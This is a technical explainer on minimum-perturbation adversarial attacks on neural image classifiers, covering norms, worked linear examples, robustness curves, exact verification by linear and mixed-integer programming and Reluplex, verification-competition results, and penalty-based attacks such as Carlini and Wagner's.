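# Minimum-perturbation attacks on neural classifiers: formulations, loss functions and optimisers

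## What is a minimum-perturbation attack, and what does it measure?

A minimum-perturbation attack, also called a minimum-norm attack, searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a neural classifier give a different answer. It is mainly used to measure how fragile a network is. If a tiny change to a photograph is enough to alter the network's answer, the network is fragile at that photograph. The sizes of the smallest changes across a test set describe how fragile it is in general.

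The need for such a measurement goes back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that invisible changes to an image could make accurate networks misclassify it. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples. The many attacks developed since differ in how they formulate the search, the loss function that scores its progress, and the optimiser that minimises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported that the choice of loss can dramatically change how well an attack works. It is harder to determine whether the loss matters more than the optimiser, and doing so requires a clear account of what an attack measures.

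### Logits, boundary and attacker

An image classifier takes a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel for a greyscale picture and three per pixel for a colour one. Its layers turn the list into raw scores called logits, Z, one per class. A final function, the softmax, exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the outputs are positive, add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the network's label is the class with the highest logit.

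The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie. It divides the space of possible images into regions with one label each, so a change that alters the label has to cross it. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) explain in *SuperDeepFool* that, under Euclidean distance, the smallest successful change ends on the boundary and meets it at a right angle.

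Most attacks in this literature are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the architecture and every parameter, and can therefore compute how each logit responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption as conservative but realistic, since an attacker with only black-box access can train a substitute network, attack that, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original model. The assumption is even easier to justify for measurement, because the evaluator usually has the model and is looking for the worst case.

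A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner ran targeted attacks against every wrong class and reported the easiest, average and hardest cases (on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they sampled 100 targets). The easiest case also solves the untargeted problem, and they say an untargeted attack takes less computation but is often less accurate. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, still run separate attacks targeting the nine most likely wrong classes, even though any wrong label will do, because a fixed target can help the search find a smaller perturbation.

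### The formal problem

Write x for the input, y for its true label and δ for the change. In the form that Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, give it, the untargeted problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ, subject to
label(x + δ) ≠ y, and
every coordinate of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

The last line is the box constraint, which keeps x + δ a valid image. For a targeted attack with chosen class t, the middle line becomes label(x + δ) = t. For an untargeted attack, the solution is δ = 0 if the network already misclassifies x, so a network with 80% accuracy has a distance of zero on a fifth of its test set. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead requires the label to differ from the network's original prediction, which changes the result only for inputs that the network already misclassified.

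The double bars stand for a measure of size, and four are in common use. Take a change of 0.3 to one pixel, none to a second and −0.4 to a third. Its L0 size is 2, the number of coordinates that changed. Its L1 size is 0.7, the sum of the absolute changes. Its L2 size is 0.5, the Euclidean length, and its L-infinity size is 0.4, the largest single change. (For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels rather than colour channels in L0, so published L0 figures are not always comparable.)

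The same change to a large input can be small by one of these measures and large by another. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, has 3,072 coordinates. Shifting every one of them by 8/255, the customary L-infinity budget for that set, produces a change with an L2 size of about 1.7 and an L1 size of about 96, well above the customary budgets of 0.5 and 12 in those measures. Choosing a measure therefore means choosing which kind of change to guard against. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which measure is best, and note that none of them matches human perception.

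### A case that can be solved by hand

The minimum-perturbation problem has a closed-form solution for a linear classifier but not for a deep network, and most attacks rely on the linear case at some step.

Suppose an input has two coordinates, a and b, and the classifier gives one label when the score 3a + 4b − 5 is positive and the other when it is negative. At the point (2, 1) the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. An attack has to bring it down to zero. (Strictly it must go a hair further, since zero is a tie, which is why careful definitions speak of an infimum rather than a minimum.) Leave the box constraint aside for now. The cheapest route depends on how one measures the change:

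| Measure | Largest fall in score per unit of change | Distance to the boundary | Where the cheapest change lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5/7 | (9/7, 2/7) |
| L2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 1 | (1.4, 0.2) |
| L1 | 4 | 5/4 | (2, −1/4) |

The L-infinity norm counts only the largest change to any coordinate, so the best attack lowers both coordinates by the same amount, and each unit of change lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7. The L1 norm adds up the changes to both coordinates, so the best attack changes only b, which has the larger weight, and each unit of change lowers the score by 4. Under L2, the best attack lowers the coordinates in proportion to their weights (3, 4), and a step of length 1 lowers the score by exactly 5.

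The second column is the dual norm of the weights, which is the most that a change of size 1 can move the score. The dual of Lp is Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other and L2 is its own dual. The distance to a linear boundary is the absolute score divided by the dual norm of the weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this formula, and *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives it for all three norms.

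By Hölder's inequality, a change of L-infinity size s lowers this score by at most 7s, so every change smaller than 5/7 fails. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) presents this lower bound as a certificate of robustness. Subtracting 5/7 from both coordinates brings the score to zero, so the minimum distance is exactly 5/7.

L0 has no dual norm in this sense, but changing one coordinate is enough, so the L0 distance is 1. The box constraint can change the distance. If neither coordinate may go below zero, the L1 solution in the table is no longer valid. The smallest valid L1 change lowers b to 0, which reduces the score by 4, and lowers a by 1/3, which reduces it by the remaining 1. The L1 distance is then 4/3 instead of 5/4.

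With more than two classes, there is one such boundary between the predicted class and each other class. The distance to each boundary is the gap between the two classes' logits divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest logit. In L2, if a class's logit is 2 below the top logit and the weight difference has norm 1, its boundary is at distance 2. If another class's logit is 3 below the top but the weight difference has norm 6, its boundary is at distance 0.5.

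The L-infinity row also explains much of why adversarial examples exist. Its dual norm is a sum over all coordinates, so it grows with their number. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this the core of their account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n weights of average magnitude m, an imperceptible change of ε to every coordinate can shift the score by εmn. For 3,072 weights with an average magnitude of 0.01 and a change of 8/255, the shift is about 0.96.

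In a deep network, the gradient of the score replaces the weights. Pintor and colleagues divide the score by the dual norm of this gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary. The gradient changes from point to point, so the estimate is good only when the boundary is nearby. The problem is also non-convex, so a search can settle on a boundary point that is closer than those around it but not the closest overall.

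### Fixed-budget attacks

A fixed-budget attack, by contrast, sets a distance ε in advance and looks for any misclassified input within that distance of the original, usually by maximising the loss.

The simplest example is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It takes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

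x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

For a linear classifier, this is the best possible L-infinity attack. In the example above, a budget of 0.5 takes the point to (1.5, 0.5), where the score is still 1.5 and the attack fails. A budget of 1 takes it to (1, 0), where the score is −2 and the attack succeeds. Neither run gives the distance to the boundary, which is 5/7. One step is a crude attack on a deep network, but it was enough for the models of the time. With ε = 0.25 on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues made one undefended network misclassify 89.4% of the test images.

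Projected gradient descent repeats the step at a smaller size. After each step it projects the result into the permitted region, which for L-infinity means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool for testing networks and for training them on attacked inputs. They also checked how much the starting point matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar loss values. This is decent evidence that the attack reliably finds high loss inside a ball of fixed size, though Mądry and colleagues concede that it cannot rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. That loss is a different quantity from the distance to the boundary.

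*AttackBench* (2024) points out that the minimum-norm problem is the harder of the two, because the attack must both find an adversarial example and reduce the size of its perturbation. Solving it also provides more information.

### The robustness-perturbation curve

A fixed-budget attack yields one number per test set, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly at the chosen ε. Minimum distances give that share for every ε at once. If d(x) is the distance for input x, the robustness-perturbation curve is

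ρ(ε) = share of inputs with d(x) > ε.

Suppose five inputs have distances 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.1. The curve starts at 80%, the ordinary accuracy, drops to 60% at ε = 0.2 and 20% at 0.5, and reaches zero at 1.1. As *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) notes, running the attack once on each input is enough to draw the curve. A fixed-budget attack has to be rerun at every budget. To get a curve from AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks that reports accuracy at one budget, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets per network and interpolate.

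The whole curve is useful even if everyone agrees on a standard budget, because the curves of different networks cross. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and then varied the L2 budget; 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. A ranking at one ε may therefore not hold at another.

The choice of distance measure can also change the shape of the curve. For a linear classifier it only stretches the curve, because the distances in L1, L2 and L-infinity are always in the same proportion (5/4 to 1 to 5/7 in the example). Göpfert and colleagues show that this no longer holds when the boundary is curved, using points placed around a parabola, all at an L2 distance of 1 from it. Under L2 every point fails at the same budget, so the curve has a single step, but under L1 and L-infinity the points fail at different budgets, so it has several.

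### Upper and lower bounds

So far we have treated d(x) as known, but an attack gives only an upper bound on it. The attack returns the size of a change that worked, and the smallest such change can be no larger. A better attack can only lower this bound, and a failed attack gives no bound. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) centres its treatment on the warning that when an attack fails, the network may be robust or the search may have failed to find a change that works.

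Such a measurement can therefore overestimate a network's robustness but never underestimate it. A curve drawn from attack distances lies on or above the true curve, and a weak attack can put it far above. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average ratio of the perturbation's L2 norm to the image's. It was 0.0019 with their own attack and 0.047 with the fast gradient sign method, about 25 times larger. The comparison is slightly unfair to the fast gradient sign method, which is designed for L-infinity and used one ε for all images, but anyone who had relied on it would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

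Defensive distillation is the best-known defence whose robustness was overestimated. It trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, and it had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then used stronger attacks and succeeded every time. Later evaluations routinely make smaller corrections. For example, Pintor and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network whose developers claimed 62.5% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, but by 2021 the best evaluation had found 59.5%. Comparisons between networks can also be wrong, because an attack may come close to the true minimum distance on one network and stay far from it on another.

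A lower bound requires a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label. The simplest proof uses a limit on how fast the logits can change. If the gap between the top logit and a rival is m, and it shrinks by at most L per unit of change in the input, the rival cannot overtake the top logit at any distance below m/L. The smallest such distance over all rivals is the lower bound. For a linear classifier, L is the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and the bound is exact. For a deep network, a limit that holds for all inputs is found by multiplying the worst-case limits of the layers, and the resulting distance is often far too small to be useful.

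*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists two further ways to certify robustness. Formal verification computes how far the logits can move within a given region. Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote, classifying many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise and taking the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and the winning label gets at least 90% of the votes, that label cannot change within an L2 distance of about 0.64 from the input. This guarantee applies to the vote, not the original network, and holds only with high probability because it is based on a finite sample of noise.

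Suppose an attack succeeds with a change of size 0.5, and a proof shows that no change of size up to 0.2 can succeed. The smallest successful change lies somewhere between the two, but we can't tell from these numbers alone whether the attack is weak or the proof is loose. Finding the exact distance is computationally hard, even for networks built from ReLU units, a common type that leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

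## Can the smallest change be computed exactly, or by linear programming?

Networks built from ReLU units are piecewise linear. As long as every unit stays on the same side of zero, each logit is a linear function of the image, so the smallest change can be found by linear programming, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard solvers handle many thousands of variables. But a large network has an enormous number of linear pieces, and the nearest adversarial example may lie in any of them.

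*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani et al., 2016) searched only the linear piece that contains the original image, which is fast but can miss the minimum. Exact methods search every piece the perturbation could reach. They can take seconds or days, depending mostly on how many ReLUs have inputs that could be either positive or negative.

### Adversarial frequency and severity

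Bastani and colleagues wanted to replace a circular test in which researchers trained a network on adversarial examples from one attack, then reported that the same attack succeeded less often. The network might only have learned to resist that attack.

Their measure starts from what they call the pointwise robustness of a network at an image x*. This is the minimum distance d(x*) in L-infinity, with the network's own prediction as the reference label. Two statistics then describe a whole test set:

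adversarial frequency = share of inputs with d(x) ≤ ε
adversarial severity = average of d(x) over the inputs with d(x) ≤ ε

Suppose four images have distances of 5, 10, 18 and 40 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and ε is 20. The frequency is 75% and the severity is 11. A smaller severity is worse because the failures lie closer to the original images. Apart from images that the network already misclassifies, the frequency is one minus the height of the robustness-perturbation curve at ε. Bastani and colleagues treat frequency as more important than severity, and they set ε to 20 in all their experiments.

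Severity is hard to compare between attacks. A better attack finds shorter distances, but it also adds new images to the average, often with distances just under ε, so the average can rise.

### The network as a linear program

The encoding gives every unit in the network its own variable. Each unit in a fully connected or convolutional layer gets one linear equation, which sets it equal to a weighted sum of units in the previous layer plus a constant. A set of inequalities makes class t the prediction by requiring its logit to be at least as large as each other logit. The program minimises the distance ε subject to −ε ≤ xᵢ − x*ᵢ ≤ ε for every coordinate i.

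All of this is linear except the ReLUs. A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies

(z < 0 and y = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and y = z).

The points that satisfy a list of linear conditions form a convex set, which a solver can search efficiently. An "or" joins two such sets, and the result is generally not convex. (Max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several inputs, involve a similar choice.)

Bastani and colleagues remove the "or" by running the network on the original image and keeping whichever case holds there:

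if z ≤ 0 at the original image, require z ≤ 0 and y = 0;
if z > 0 at the original image, require z ≥ 0 and y = z.

The formula in their paper swaps the two output equations, so an inactive ReLU would pass on its input and an active one would output zero. This must be a misprint, since it contradicts the paper's definition of the ReLU encoding.

Each inequality on z confines the image to one side of a flat surface. Together, the inequalities define a region around the original image in which no ReLU switches, and the linear program describes the network exactly within that region. Any solution is therefore a real adversarial example, except for rounding and ties. Bastani and colleagues justify searching only this region by citing Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples come from the linearity of networks. That argument makes the region a reasonable place to look, but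 it doesn't show that the nearest adversarial example is there.

A network with one input and one ReLU is enough to show what can go wrong. Let the margin of the original class over its only rival be

2 + x − 5 max(0, x − 1),

and start at x = 0, where the margin is 2. The ReLU's input is −1, so it is inactive. The linear program requires x ≤ 1 and treats the margin as 2 + x, which reaches zero at x = −2, a distance of 2. To the right, the margin first rises to 3 at x = 1. Then the ReLU switches on, the margin becomes 7 − 4x, and it reaches zero at x = 1.75. The true minimum distance is 1.75, and the linear program overestimates it by about 14%. If a box constraint kept x above −1, the linear program would have no solution at all, although the adversarial example at 1.75 would still be valid.

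A convolutional network has thousands of ReLU inequalities, but few of them affect the answer. In a small illustration with eight hidden units, Bastani and colleagues note that six of the eight inequalities do not bound the region. Their solver therefore starts with only the equations, checks the solution against all the inequalities, adds those the solution violates, and solves again. In the example above, the equations alone give x = 0, which violates the requirement that the rival win. Adding that requirement gives x = −2, which satisfies every constraint, so the solver stops without adding x ≤ 1. The answer is still optimal for the full program, because adding the missing constraints could not have made the distance smaller. On LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, this method reduced the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

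The method can overestimate the distance for two reasons. It searches only a restricted region, as in the example, and Bastani and colleagues save time by trying only one target label, the class with the second-highest score. The nearest boundary can belong to a different class, as the linear classifier with several classes showed. Running the program once per label would remove this second source of error but not the first. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, also ask what the method should do when a ReLU's input is exactly zero at the original image. The rule above counts such a unit as inactive, so the program still runs, but it ignores the region where the unit is active, which may be just as close.

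### What the linear program found

On the original LeNet, the linear program gave an adversarial frequency of 7.15%, compared with 1.32% for the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which uses the L-BFGS-B optimiser. Both figures are lower bounds on the true frequency, so the higher one is closer to it. The fast gradient sign method with the same ε of 20 fooled the network on one of 10,000 test images.

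Part of the gap between L-BFGS-B and the linear program may come from the distance measure. Szegedy and colleagues designed their attack for L2, but Bastani and colleagues write its objective with L-infinity and score its results in L-infinity. If the tool they ran still minimised L2, it was at a disadvantage.

The linear program found more than five times as many failures as L-BFGS-B. Its severity was 12.4, against 11.9 for L-BFGS-B, so a reader comparing severities alone could wrongly conclude that it was the weaker attack.

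Bastani and colleagues then fine-tuned LeNet on adversarial examples from each attack and measured the results with both. After two rounds of fine-tuning they had these figures:

| Version of LeNet | Test accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS-B | Frequency by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS-B examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Fine-tuned on linear-program examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

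Fine-tuning on L-BFGS-B examples removed a quarter of the failures as measured by L-BFGS-B but less than 3% as measured by the linear program, which shows that the network had overfitted to one attack. Fine-tuning on linear-program examples did better, but the drop from 7.15% to 5.03% could also reflect overfitting, since the linear program supplied both the training examples and the score. The more independent evidence is the modest fall from 1.32% to 1.12% under L-BFGS-B.

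They also tried a larger network, a 23-layer network-in-network classifier for CIFAR-10 with 91.31% accuracy. The linear program took 10 to 15 seconds per image and gave an adversarial frequency of 61.5%, with a severity of 2.82, so the changes it found averaged about 1% of the pixel range. Fine-tuning lowered the frequency only to 59.6%. The 61.5% is again a lower bound, and perhaps a loose one, because the linear region around an image is likely to be small in a network with so many layers, and an adversarial example just outside that region would not count.

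### Searching every case

Without the restriction, each ReLU can again be either active or inactive. A network with n ReLUs therefore has up to 2ⁿ combinations, each of which is a separate linear program. For 300 ReLUs, that is up to about 10⁹⁰ programs.

Katz and colleagues proved that there is unlikely to be a general shortcut. Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce an output in a given range, from inputs in a given range, is NP-complete. The proof translates 3-SAT, a classic hard problem, into a network. In 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list contains at least one true statement out of three. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

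1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

Each clause's result is 1 if any of its three literals is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds these results, so the total equals the number of clauses only when every clause is true. A fast method for deciding whether the network can reach that total would therefore also solve 3-SAT, for which nobody has a fast general method.

A solver can perform well on real networks even if the problem is hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a tentative value for every variable and repairs violated limits one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the ReLU would produce for that input. It repairs the mismatch by adjusting one of the two values, much as it would repair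 a violated limit. The solver splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case only after the same ReLU has needed five repairs.

During the search, Reluplex also tightens the bounds on the variables. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input can't be negative, or can't be positive, the unit needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, none of the others needed a split.

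Reluplex was tested on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Reluplex determines whether any input within distance δ gets a different label, and a binary search over δ then finds the minimum distance to any desired precision. At one test point, it took 24 seconds to find an adversarial input within 0.05 and 609 seconds to prove that there was none within 0.025, so the minimum is between those two distances. Proofs became slower as the radius grew. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for 0.1.

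### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can express a ReLU's "or" with one variable a that must be 0 or 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, first compute limits l and u such that the ReLU's input z always lies between them. If l is negative and u is positive, they impose

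y ≥ 0,
y ≥ z,
y ≤ u·a,
y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and setting a = 1 forces y = z. The program then minimises the distance subject to these constraints and the requirement that another class score highest. The distance can be L1, L2 or L-infinity without adding more integer variables.

In the one-ReLU example, the linear program has already found an adversarial point at distance 2, so the minimum distance is at most 2. Between x = −2 and x = 2, the ReLU's input x − 1 runs from −3 to 1. With a = 0, the best solution is x = −2, as before. With a = 1, the margin is 7 − 4x and the best solution is x = 1.75. The solver returns the smaller distance, 1.75, which is the true minimum.

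Trying every setting of a few hundred binary variables would take too long, so the solver uses branch and bound. It first lets each variable take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. This relaxed problem includes every true solution along with some spurious ones, so its minimum is a lower bound on the true distance. The solver then fixes one variable at 0 and at 1, computes a new lower bound for each case, and discards any case whose bound is at least the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

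How many cases remain depends heavily on l and u, as the same example shows. Suppose the question is whether any change up to a given radius can flip the label:

- For a radius of 2, the relaxed problem allows y = 0.5 at x = 0. The margin there would be −0.5, although the true margin is 2. The relaxation settles nothing, and the solver has to split.
- For a radius of 1.5, the ReLU's input runs only from −2.5 to 0.5. The relaxed margin never falls below 0.5, which proves without any split that no such change works.
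- For a radius of 0.5, the ReLU's input is always negative. The ReLU is always inactive and needs no variable a.

Tjeng and colleagues first compute these limits with interval arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise, then solve linear programs for tighter limits only where the sign of z is still in doubt. They also use separate values for l and u. On one MNIST network, replacing these with a symmetric limit raised the average time per image from 3.5 seconds to well over an hour.

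This probably explains much of a reversal in the early results, since the formulation can matter as much here as the choice of solver. When Katz and colleagues gave eight simple ACAS Xu queries to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, it solved three in about a second each and hit the four-hour limit on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Later the same year, Tjeng and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to compute minimum distances on MNIST two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, though they took the Reluplex times from another group's experiments.

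### Why undecided ReLUs set the cost

If limits l and u prove that a ReLU is always active or always inactive for the changes under consideration, the unit is just another linear equation. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. Tjeng and colleagues measured both quantities on MNIST networks at an L-infinity radius of 0.1:

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs (average) | Time per image (average) |
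|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional | for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | on attacked images | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | on attacked images | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | for provable robustness | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, yet one takes almost 40 times as long as the other. The network with 500 ReLUs takes longer than the one with 48,064. The number of undecided ReLUs doesn't fully explain these differences, since the slowest network has fewer of them than the small convolutional network trained on attacked images. But the slowest network was the only one for which the limits on the logits never ruled out any wrong class in advance, so the solver had to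 consider all nine every time.

The radius matters for the same reason. A larger radius widens the input range of every ReLU and leaves more of them undecided, which probably explains why proofs were slow at large δ in the Reluplex experiments. A good attack can help an exact solver because the distance it finds is an upper bound on the minimum, so the solver never has to search beyond that distance.

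For two of their MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues settled every test image at every radius they tried, either finding an adversarial example or proving that none exists. At a radius of 0.1, the small convolutional network trained for provable robustness could be fooled on exactly 4.38% of images. They also tested a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 107,496 units, and only 0.31% of the images reached the 20-minute time limit. But that network had been trained to make proofs easy and misclassified 73% of unaltered test images, so the result is weak evidence that exact methods can handle useful networks of that size.

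### How large a network can verifiers handle now?

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition tests solvers on common hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. In most of the tasks, the solver checks whether a property holds over a fixed range of inputs. Finding a minimum distance takes a series of these checks, about seven to narrow the interval that contains it to a hundredth of its original width.

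The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, still splits on undecided ReLUs. It propagates linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer instead of solving a full linear program for each case. These bounds are quick to compute on a graphics processor. The tool still offers mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

The 2026 competition results also suggest that splitting helps much more with proofs than with finding counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for counterexamples with projected gradient descent and then tries a proof by bound propagation, with no splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982.

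α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. That sounds close to complete, but nearly a third of the tasks concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The more telling ones are 400 tasks on residual image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and a limit of 100 seconds each. Since α,β-CROWN left only 209 tasks unsettled in the whole track, it must have settled at least 191 of these. The vision transformers that classify images are miniature versions, with two or three layers, fewer than 80,000 parameters and changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. Others appear in a benchmark of image generators, whose networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The largest network on the list is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values,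 and a place on the list doesn't mean that any tool can solve the harder ones.

A finished proof is reliable only if the software that produced it is. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. One of their benchmarks checks for such errors by turning 3-SAT formulas with known answers into networks, an approach similar to the proof by Katz and colleagues. Rounding can also make different programs assign different labels to a counterexample very close to the decision boundary. Minimum-distance solutions are especially prone to this because they lie on the boundary by definition.

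Even the best verifier can fail to reach an answer on reasonably accurate networks of moderate size. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks for provable robustness and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. Overall, 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity radius of 2/255, the verifier proved the standard network robust on 66.0% of the images and timed out on 6.6%. For a wider version of the same network, the figures were 60.3% and 14.3%. The true share of robust images is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so either could be the more robust.

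## How does adding a penalty turn the problem into one that gradient descent can solve?

Exact solvers time out on networks far smaller than those in everyday use, so most attacks use gradients to find an approximate answer. Gradient descent cannot handle the label constraint directly. A slight change to a pixel almost always leaves the label unchanged, and the label switches abruptly at the decision boundary, so its gradient is either zero or undefined. The logits, however, change continuously with the image. An attack can therefore replace the constraint with a loss, computed from the logits, that falls as the target class gets closer to being predicted, then minimise a weighted sum of the distance and this loss.

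### The first attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took this approach in the attack that first produced adversarial examples. For a target class t, they

minimise c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), with every coordinate of x + δ between 0 and 1.

They used L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and directly handles upper and lower limits on the variables. They repeated the minimisation with different values of c to find the one that gave the closest adversarial example.

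The attack worked on every network studied. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, an average (root-mean-square) change of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to make the network misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the same network, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate.

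In their formula c multiplies the distance. Most later work puts it on the loss instead, and so does everything below:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), with every coordinate of x + δ between 0 and 1.

(The difference is a common source of confusion. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds. But with c on the distance, a small c makes distance cheap and success easy, so they must have meant the largest.)

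Carlini and Wagner require f to be zero or negative when the target class wins and positive otherwise. Many functions qualify. The one they chose, after comparing seven, is the logit-margin loss:

f(x′) = max(0, highest other logit − target logit).

They also square the L2 distance and allow a cut-off of −κ instead of 0, which makes the optimiser continue until the target class leads by κ. For the smallest perturbation, κ is 0.

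### Is the new problem equivalent to the old one?

Carlini and Wagner call the two problems equivalent, in the sense that for some c they have the same optimal solution. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the penalty gives the exact answer for convex losses but only an approximation for neural networks. Which of them is right depends on whether the loss has a cut-off and whether the optimiser can find a global minimum.

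The one-ReLU network from the previous section is a good test. Starting from x = 0, the linear program found the adversarial point at x = −2 and missed the nearer one at x = 1.75. With the logit-margin loss and squared distance, the penalty attack minimises

x² + c·max(0, 2 + x − 5 max(0, x − 1)).

When c is 3, the lowest value on the left is 3.75, at x = −1.5, which is not adversarial. At x = 1.75 the loss is zero and the value is 1.75², or about 3.06. The global minimum is therefore at x = 1.75, the true answer, and the same holds for every c above about 2.06.

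A point that stops short of the boundary has a smaller distance term than one on the boundary, but it adds c times the remaining loss to the objective. Once c exceeds the largest ratio of the reduction in distance to the remaining loss, stopping short always gives a higher objective than reaching the boundary. This holds even without convexity, provided the loss is zero once the target wins and reaches zero at a nonzero slope. If the margin were squared, the loss would flatten out near the boundary, and no finite c would be large enough.

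Without the cut-off, the equivalence can fail. The objective becomes x² plus c times the margin itself, which keeps falling after the rival has won. For c below 4/3 the global minimum is at x = −c/2, where the original class still wins. At 4/3 it jumps to x = 2c, which is about 2.67. No value of c puts it at 1.75, and the shortest perturbation it can give is 52% too long. With a convex loss there would be no jump. The minimum would move steadily towards the boundary as c grew and cross it at the closest point, which is presumably what Szegedy and colleagues had in mind. (Even then, the loss must have the same value all along the boundary. Cross-entropy has this property with two classes but not generally with more.)

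So Carlini and Wagner's claim holds for the loss they chose, but not for every loss that meets their definition. The claim is also about global minima, whereas gradient descent finds local ones. In the example, the objective increases with x at x = 0, so gradient descent moves left. If c is below 4, it stops at −c/2 and the attack fails. If c is 4 or more, it stops at −2. Small steps cannot reach 1.75 because the margin first rises to a peak at x = 1.

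Carlini and Wagner address this by restarting gradient descent from several random points, drawn from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. Here that radius would be 2, so one random start in four would land to the right of x = 1, and gradient descent with c = 4 would then go to 1.75. In thousands of dimensions, the odds of a useful start are much harder to know. The code for the L2 attack, *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), starts every run from the original image.

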